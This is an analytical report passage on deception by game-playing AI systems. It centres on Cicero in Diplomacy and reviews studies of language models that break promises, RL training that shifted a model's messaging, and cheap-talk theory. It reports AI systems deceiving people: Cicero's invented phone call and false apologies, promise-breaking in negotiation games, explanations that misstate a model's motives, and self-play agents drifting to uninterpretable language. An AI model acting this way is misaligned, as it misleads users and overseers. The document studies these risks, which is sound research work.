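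The researchers had thousands of human games from webDiplomacy, so they used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to label the messages. They tested it on 128 messages that three of the paper's authors had labelled by hand. The three authors' agreement with each other was 0.678, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, so even people who knew the categories well often disagreed. The researchers also used these 128 messages to choose among three models and four prompts, which tends to make the chosen model and prompt look more accurate than they are. Agreement was good for apologies and compliments but weak for personal thoughts.

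In the human games, players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest link, with a correlation of 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. The tactics may not have caused even this small effect, since a player who is doing well has more to talk about. However, eventual winners used more of the tactics than losers with the same number of centres, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

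To compare people with models, Li and colleagues took 1,000 human negotiations and had three models each write a single reply in a player's place. They averaged how often each tactic appeared per sentence, which gives a list of eight numbers for the people (h) and another for each model (m). The distance between them is

√ Σ (m_k − h_k)²

where k runs over the eight tactics. Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, came closest to people. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been through extra training on reasoning was furthest away, particularly in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models fell short on personal thoughts and reassurance. The shortfall in personal thoughts may say as much about the judge, which was least reliable on that tactic.

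Further training on 18,420 human messages from successful turns made all three models more humanlike. Nobody tested whether it also made them better at Diplomacy, and writing a single reply doesn't require a model to handle the later consequences of its message.

### Training a model to win

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a reinforcement learning run that included messages, unlike Cicero's. Qwen3-235B played full-press games through the harness from Duffy and colleagues, and training adjusted everything it wrote, including messages, diary entries and orders.

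The model played each starting situation 16 times. For game i, training computed

A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_16) / 16

where R is the game's total reward. It then made the model's outputs more likely if A was positive and less likely if A was negative. If a lie helped France capture an extra centre, training would reinforce the lie along with the orders, and likewise for an honest offer that had the same effect.

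The model received 1 point for each supply centre it gained, a smaller bonus for holding more than it started with, and 0.02 points for each message it sent during a movement phase. Cicero's planner penalized departures from human play, but this training had no penalty for diverging from the original model.

To find out what changed, Yan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many features, some of which match recognisable ideas. They ran the game transcripts through a different model, Gemma 3, and looked for features that became more or less common as training went on. They also had language models summarise the games and suggest what had changed.

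As training progressed, the model increasingly wrote like an emperor, using royal titles and referring to Napoleon. It also issued more ultimatums and more often divided the map into "my" territory and "yours". Volunteers asked which of two excerpts came from later in training were right about half the time without a hint, and every time when told about the territorial claims. Hints about imperial role-play and ultimatums raised their accuracy by 35 and 32 percentage points, respectively. Each figure comes from only a handful of excerpts.

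The evidence doesn't show that the model became more deceptive. One summary suggested that it increasingly proposed peace just before attacking, but volunteers given this hint picked the later excerpt only 25% of the time, less often than without the hint. A similar suggestion also failed an automated test. However, the excerpts were only 250 tokens long, too short in most cases to include both a peace offer and the attack that follows, so the tests could easily have missed a real increase.

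Fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a centre, and as a side effect the model learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing, so training had apparently strengthened a general habit of repetition. A habit of making false promises could spread to similar tasks in the same way, but nobody has shown that it does.

Yan and colleagues also tried giving the trained model's habits to an untrained one by adding ten of them, with examples, to its prompt. The average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They describe ten games in each condition, but the test statistic they report (t = 2.91) fits 20 games in each. With ten, it would be about 2.06, which is borderline significant. The ten habits also included strategic advice, such as attacking Germany, so the gain may have had little to do with ultimatums or royal titles.

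The games lasted only ten phases, or about three game years. A player that breaks its word in such a short game faces little retaliation, so the model might have learned to keep its word more often if the games had been longer.

### A language model that only gives orders

Language models can also play Diplomacy without talking. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) trained one for no-press games, where it writes only orders.

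DipLLM chooses orders one unit at a time, and each choice takes account of the earlier ones. If a^1 to a^D are the orders for a player's D units and s is the position, the probability of the whole set is

π(a^1, …, a^D | s) = π(a^1 | s) × π(a^2 | s, a^1) × … × π(a^D | s, a^1, …, a^(D−1))

A player with ten units and about 26 possible orders for each can choose from roughly 10^14 sets of orders. DipLLM chooses an order for one unit at a time, so it makes only ten decisions with about 26 options each. This suits a language model, which also generates text one token at a time.

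DipLLM's training examples came from games played by an older Diplomacy program. Xu and colleagues scored the possible orders with piKL, the planning method that Cicero used, and trained the model to prefer orders that scored well and resembled human play. They report that DipLLM outplays Cicero in no-press games with 1.5% as much training data, although they had to estimate the amount of Cicero's data from the computing power it used.

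DipLLM began as a general language model, so it had learned from ordinary text how people bargain, flatter and threaten. But it produces only orders, not messages to other players. It could still mislead a neighbour, as Diplodocus did, by giving a friendly-looking support before attacking.

### Announcements chosen from a list

A model can also break its word in a game with only a few possible messages. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six simple games where each player announces an action and then privately chooses one. Game theorists call this kind of announcement cheap talk, meaning that it isn't binding and doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff.

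In one of the games, three fishermen share a lake, and each may catch up to five fish. If they catch more than nine in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. There are only six possible announcements, one for each number of fish from zero to five, and the rules give the exact payoff for every combination of catches. The researchers could therefore test every combination of announcements. Treating the players as interchangeable reduced the number of combinations for five players from 7,776 to 252.

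The models did not do what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6%. On average, the models broke their promises 72.9% of the time when doing so would benefit them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would benefit them at the group's expense.

Shi and colleagues call every such departure a lie, but their experiment measures how readily a model abandons a commitment attributed to it. The researchers chose the announcements and then told the model it had made them ("You publicly announced ..."), so none of the departures is a lie in the sense of a statement the speaker believes false. Nobody was misled either, because the other players existed only in the prompt.

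The instructions also told the model to maximise its payout, and in some games this almost settles the matter. In the public goods game, each of n players has five tokens and may contribute some of them to a pool, which grows by half and is then divided equally. A player who contributes a tokens receives

(5 − a) + 1.5 × (total contributions) / n

With three players, a player loses 1 for each token contributed and gets back 0.5, so contributing nothing is best for the player whatever anyone has announced. A model that ignored the announcements and maximised its payout would break five of the six possible promises, or 83%. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B all broke exactly 83%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke 42% and Qwen3-30B none, so the instruction didn't force every model to behave this way.

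Breaking a promise could also be considerate. Suppose one fisherman announces a catch of two fish and two others announce four each. If all three keep their word, they will catch ten and destroy the lake. The first fisherman can save it for everyone by catching only one, but that broken promise still counts towards the 56.6%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that models mostly break promises without saying so. They had GPT-5.1 rate the models' explanations in 20,428 cases, and about half of the explanations never mentioned the announcement. The share ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini. However, the prompt asked for only "brief reasoning", so leaving out the announcement is weak evidence that the model had overlooked it.

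An explanation can be misleading even when it mentions the announcement. After the researchers announced a catch of zero fish for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model caught five and wrote, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". GPT-5.1 gave this explanation the highest score for strategic awareness, although Claude was supplying a motive for a decision it had never made, much as Cicero gave Russia a reason for having attacked it.

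## What free text adds to an agent's options

A program can mislead without free text. Libratus bluffed with bets, Diplodocus's orders made it look friendly, and the models in the fishing game broke promises chosen from a list of six. If free text made Cicero different, the difference must be in what it could deceive players about and how far the effects could spread.

The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

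1. The rules of a game fix what each legal move does to the position.
2. No rule fixes what a message does. A message has an effect only through what its reader comes to believe.
3. A message in English can be about anything.
4. So when an agent can write to other players in English, the rules no longer limit what it can bring about.

On this view, Diplomacy without conversation is a closed game, though one too large to search. Conversation makes it a rich domain because the known rules no longer set firm limits on what may happen.

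Messages work mostly by changing beliefs, but they can affect an opponent in other ways. A long message uses up some of an opponent's five minutes, and an insult can make a player careless without telling them anything. These effects give an agent more options, so they are not a reason to reject the argument.

An agent that can write free text still faces limits. The rules limit what happens on the board, since no message can make an illegal order legal. Away from the board, the limits depend on what readers will believe and what they can do about it. For example, a message about a bank account moves no money unless a reader with access to the account acts on it.

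### When a listener should believe a message

Negotiation in Diplomacy is cheap talk, like the announcements in the fishing game. Farrell and Rabin point out in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can still affect payoffs because people respond to them.

In their simplest example, a company called Rayco is hiring Sally, whose ability is high or low with equal probability. Only Sally knows which. Rayco has a demanding job that suits high ability and an undemanding one that suits low ability.

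| Sally's ability | Job she gets | Rayco's payoff | Sally's payoff if she wants the job that suits her | Sally's payoff if she always wants the demanding job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Demanding | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| High | Undemanding | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | Demanding | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Low | Undemanding | 3 | 1 | 1 |

If Sally wants the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her about her ability. The only change in the last column is that a low-ability Sally gets 2 from the demanding job. She would now claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco should ignore it and offer the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to the company on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

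Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. A promise should also be self-committing, meaning that if the listener believes it, the speaker has a reason to keep it.

When Italy offers to support Austria's attack on Bohemia, it wants Austria to believe the offer whether it means to help or to take Vienna once the army has left, so the offer isn't self-signalling. If that were all the players knew, Austria should learn nothing from the offer. In practice, players routinely rely on such offers. One reason is that Italy may need Austria again next turn, so their interests partly overlap. Another is that people, as Farrell and Rabin note, seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

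Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that when the interests of a speaker and a listener overlap only in part, the speaker in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in. Wolitzky (2024) gives a version that is easy to calculate in *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT. The truth is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the listener wants to act on the true number, and the speaker wants the listener to act on a number higher by b. In equilibrium, each range is 4b longer than the one below it.

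If b is 0.05, three ranges fit: 0 to 0.13, 0.13 to 0.47, and 0.47 to 1. Four would not, because the upper three would have to be wider than the lowest by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and those differences alone add up to more than 1. The speaker can use any words in the language, but the listener can learn at most which of the three ranges is right. Once b reaches 0.25, only one range is left and talking is useless.

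In this model, the speaker's incentives limit communication, and a larger vocabulary wouldn't help. Wolitzky shows more generally that in any equilibrium of such a game, the speaker needs only one message for each response the listener might give, counting random mixtures of actions as responses.

That result depends on a fixed list of listener actions and a fixed question for the speaker to answer. Joseph Farrell's *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993) comes closer to ordinary conversation. It assumes that the players already share a language, so a listener understands even an unexpected message and only has to decide whether to believe it. In the formal version given by Lai and Lim (2018) in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, every set K of the speaker's possible types has an unused message that means "my type is in K".

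One extra message of this kind can change how people play. In Lai and Lim's experiments, a sender is equally likely to be type s or type t, and a receiver who doesn't know the type chooses an action. With the messages "s" and "t", an honest sender earns 20 either way. Lai and Lim then added a third message, which in effect means "I won't tell you".

In one game, a receiver who knows nothing about the sender's type would choose an action that pays both types 30. Both types would rather keep quiet, so the receiver can take the message "I won't tell you" at face value, and honest reporting should break down. In the other game, the same action pays type s 50 but type t only 10. Type t would rather identify itself, so a receiver who reads "I won't tell you" should conclude that the sender is s. Overall, participants reported their types honestly more often when theory predicted that honest reporting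 would survive.

Even in Farrell's model, the speaker can talk only about types listed at the start of the game. Cheap-talk theory therefore supports the premise that messages work through beliefs, but it doesn't cover a player who mentions a phone call with a girlfriend. The premise that a message can be about anything needs no theorem, because players can write about any subject in English.

### Messages that help both players

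The same channel can carry true promises. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game in which two hunters each choose between stag and rabbits. If both hunt stag, each gets 9, and if both hunt rabbits, each gets 7. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to believe it does best by keeping it. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also gains if the other hunts stag. The economist Robert Aumann concluded that the promise isn't credible. Farrell and Rabin suspected that talking would still help a good deal.

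Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that messages did help language models cooperate. Pairs of agents played ten rounds of a game with the same structure, and in half of the pairs, each agent sent its partner a one-sentence message before every round. Both agents chose the cooperative action in 55.9% of rounds without messages and 82.5% with them.

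The increase was just as large in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Both agents cooperated in 42.2% of rounds without messages and 72.3% with them. The share of individual choices that were cooperative rose from 58.6% to 82.1%. The agents played repeatedly without knowing how many rounds there would be, which gives even a selfish player some reason to cooperate. An agent going only by the payoffs of a single round should have ignored the other's promise.

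Part of the increase probably had nothing to do with trust. When two of the four models, Qwen and Granite, played without messages, most of their agents switched actions every round. Messages broke this pattern, and their cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma rose by 47 and 27 percentage points. The other two, Falcon and Gemma, switched much less without messages and gained only 9 and 11 points, so their gains are a better guide to the effect of the promises themselves.

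Lorè and colleagues also replayed the agents' decisions with different text. For Qwen, a partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 points, but unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" lowered it by 7.4. All four models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger ones might use the channel quite differently.

### Four rival explanations

Free text was only one of many differences between Cicero and a Go program. Four others could explain why Cicero deceived people:

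- Diplomacy rewards betrayal.
- Cicero learned from people who deceive one another.
- Its opponents were people, who can be misled.
- It was a more general program, with a language model that had read about much more than games.

All four probably contributed. It is harder to explain why its deceptions were about such different things, from its planned orders to an imaginary phone call, but differences among the systems in this report help to explain this.

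| System | Betrayal can pay | Learned from human games | Faced people | Has a language model | Sends free text | Explanation the comparison weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | no | no | no | no | no | none |
| Libratus | no | no | yes | no | no | human opponents |
| Diplodocus | yes | orders only | yes | no | no | rewards for betrayal, human opponents |
| DipLLM, limited to orders | yes | indirectly | no | yes | no | generality |
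| Language models in full-press games | yes | no | no | yes | yes | human games, human opponents |
| Cicero | yes | orders and messages | yes | yes | yes | |

AlphaZero differs from Cicero in every column, so comparing them gives no reason to prefer one explanation over another. This is a problem because that comparison makes free text look so important.

The poker program Libratus misled its human opponents, but only about its cards. Its bluffing shows that a program can learn to deceive without human examples to copy or allies to betray.

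The most useful comparison is Diplodocus, which played the same game as Cicero against people, with a similar planner, and could also gain by turning on a neighbour. Markus Zijlstra was wrong about what its units would do next, but he didn't form false beliefs about its private life. The game's rewards and the presence of human opponents therefore can't by themselves explain the range of Cicero's deceptions.

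Diplodocus learned from human orders, while Cicero also learned from human messages. When Meta's researchers added free text, they also added examples of how people lie in it, so comparing the two programs can't show whether Cicero's false statements come from being able to send messages or from the messages it was trained on. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train Cicero's language model on messages from unusually honest players and then see what false statements it made.

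The language models in full-press games come close to such a test, since they had no training on Diplomacy messages and played only against other models. They still broke many promises. Some of their messages also went beyond the game, as when o3 promised Kimi-K2 that it wouldn't be bothered in any future games, an offer that no set of orders could express. But these models had learned from ordinary text, in which people also lie, so the comparison weakens only the idea that Cicero needed examples from Diplomacy.

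The human examples Cicero learned from are the best explanation of what it chose to say, including its apologies and its invented girlfriend. The reward for winning explains when its planner abandoned an agreement and when its filters blocked its messages. Neither the examples nor the reward would have led Cicero to make up a phone call if it could only have given orders to its units.

DipLLM likewise suggests that a general model's wider range of things to say matters only if the model has a way to say them. Its training text described bribes and threats, but its interface gave it no way to make any. The evidence is thin, since DipLLM played against programs and Xu and colleagues weren't looking for deceptive orders, so the conclusion rests mostly on the interface.

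### A chess engine with a chat window

Suppose a chess engine playing a person gets a chat window, with a language model to write its messages. Nothing else changes, so the rules and rewards of chess stay the same and the engine still has no ally to betray.

Bakhtin and colleagues write that communication "has no value" in purely adversarial games such as chess, Go and poker. Wolitzky's lecture gives the general result that talk in a zero-sum game leaves both players with the payoffs they would get from meaningless messages. The listener can ignore what is said and the speaker can send meaningless messages, so talk can't leave either of them worse off. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can end up better off.

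That result applies to players who care only about the game and reason perfectly. Arbital's list of ways to win a real chess game includes bribing the opponent with candy. A player who would rather have the candy than the win is no longer in a zero-sum game, because both sides can gain from a deal. With a chat window, the engine could offer candy it doesn't have, distract the opponent, or claim to have found a forced win.

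With a chat window, a chess program is no longer guaranteed to act only through its moves, even though the rules of chess stay the same. An agent can therefore escape the limits of a game even when that game doesn't reward betrayal.

How likely the engine would be to misuse the chat window depends on its training. A language model trained only to imitate chess players would mostly make small talk, some of it untrue. If the developers also used game results to train its messages, the model would learn to send whatever makes people blunder.

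### Cicero with a hundred messages

Suppose instead that Cicero keeps its planner but has to choose its messages from a list of 100 sentences. Most propose or accept orders, and a few are greetings, thanks or apologies.

A Cicero limited to a fixed list of messages could still break its promises and go silent before an attack. It could also falsely apologize for missing a message if the list included that apology. It could mention a girlfriend only if someone had included a message about one.

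A list of 100 sentences offers protection because developers can read all of it and ask what would happen if each sentence were false, which nobody can do for English. The number of sentences contributes little to this protection, since ten messages in a row allow 100^10, or 10^20, combinations, about as many as a player's possible actions on a busy turn.

However, the protection would be much weaker if the human players could type whatever they liked. A player could ask whether Cicero was a person, and Cicero could pick "yes" from its list. With "yes" and "no" available, it could affirm or deny anything a player asked. To prevent this, the developers would have to limit both sides to the list, or let Cicero say yes only to proposals on it.

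Players can also give listed messages new meanings. In another part of their study, Lai and Lim gave participants two meaningless symbols, which in most groups came to stand for different types of sender. Cicero's opponents were anonymous and changed from game to game, so a private code would have been slow to develop. Such codes would be a more serious worry among programs that played each other thousands of times.

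A shorter list of possible messages can make a program look more honest than it is. Sobel (2020), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying, which depends on a message's accepted meaning, from deception, which depends on how the listener interprets it. By Sobel's informal definition, a message is deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs further from the truth than another available message would. When Cicero can write anything, it can announce that it is about to take Vienna, so a friendly question about Turkey counts as deceptive if it leaves Austria less well informed than the announcement would. If the list contains no way to announce an attack, the same question may not count as deceptive, even though Austria is no better informed.

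### Cicero among its own copies

In the last case, Cicero can still write freely in English but plays only against copies of itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran such games and found that the content of the messages hardly affected who won. This result doesn't show whether the copies deceived one another.

Sobel points out that deception is possible only if the listener is open to influence. Copies of Cicero are open to influence because each one uses its conversations to predict what the others will do. They probably also overestimate each other's loyalty a little, since Cicero tends to predict more loyalty from other players than it shows them.

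More training could remove this error. The blog post *Maybe lying can't exist* describes a predator that copies the mating signal of its prey. Once mates and predators are equally likely to send the signal, and the prey have adapted, the signal no longer moves their beliefs in the wrong direction. If deception means causing false beliefs, the predator is then no longer deceiving anyone. Similarly, copies that learned from one another's broken promises would learn how much to trust each promise. But they might stop using English, since Bakhtin and colleagues report that earlier agents trained by self-play had developed language that people couldn't interpret.

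Even without such training, a copy of Cicero couldn't come to believe that the girlfriend exists, because its planner represents other players only through the orders they may give. The message about the phone call could at most change the copy's predictions about their units. Whatever Cicero wrote to its copies would affect only the game, apart from any effect on people who later read the transcripts.

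Free text lets an agent affect things outside a game only if the recipient can understand it as more than a clue about the next move and can act on it elsewhere, which limits the channel argument. Human opponents are therefore part of how the channel works, and treating them as a competing explanation is misleading. A language model with access to a computer could also be such a recipient, since it could act on a sentence about a file or a web address.

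### Effects on the board, on beliefs and beyond

Cicero did no known harm outside Diplomacy. It took supply centres from people who trusted it, but Diplomacy players accept that risk, and the losses ended with the games. Whether its deceptions were as contained as KataGo's blunders depends on which effects we mean.

Cicero's orders in Diplomacy were like a chess engine's moves. The rules fixed the effect of every order, and the worst an order could do was destroy a player's position.

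Cicero led people to believe that it would support them, that it had missed their messages or, in one case, that it had been on the phone. The rules of Diplomacy don't limit what a player may come to believe, and some of these beliefs weren't about the game.

Cicero's messages affected players' beliefs, but nobody has reported that they led anyone to spend money, give away a secret or hurt someone. The rules of Diplomacy don't explain this. Bakhtin and colleagues note that players couldn't see one another's usernames during the games, which made it harder to continue a relationship outside them. The games lasted about two hours, filters removed off-topic messages, and Cicero's planner optimised only for supply centres. The researchers or the league's organisers could have changed any of these conditions without changing the rules.

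So Cicero's deceptions weren't contained hazards in the strict sense, even though nothing seems to have come of them. The objection is right that Cicero's games provide no example of free text causing serious harm.

They do provide some evidence that such harm is rare, but not very much. Suppose that each of Cicero's 5,277 messages had the same small probability p of causing harm outside the game, independently of the others, and that somebody had checked every message and found no harm. The largest value of p that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies

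(1 − p)^5277 = 0.05

which gives a p of about 0.06%. At that rate, a program that sent a million messages would cause harm about 570 times. The true rate is probably much lower, but Bakhtin and colleagues don't report having checked, and a figure from Cicero's games would say little about a program that was trying to affect something other than the game.
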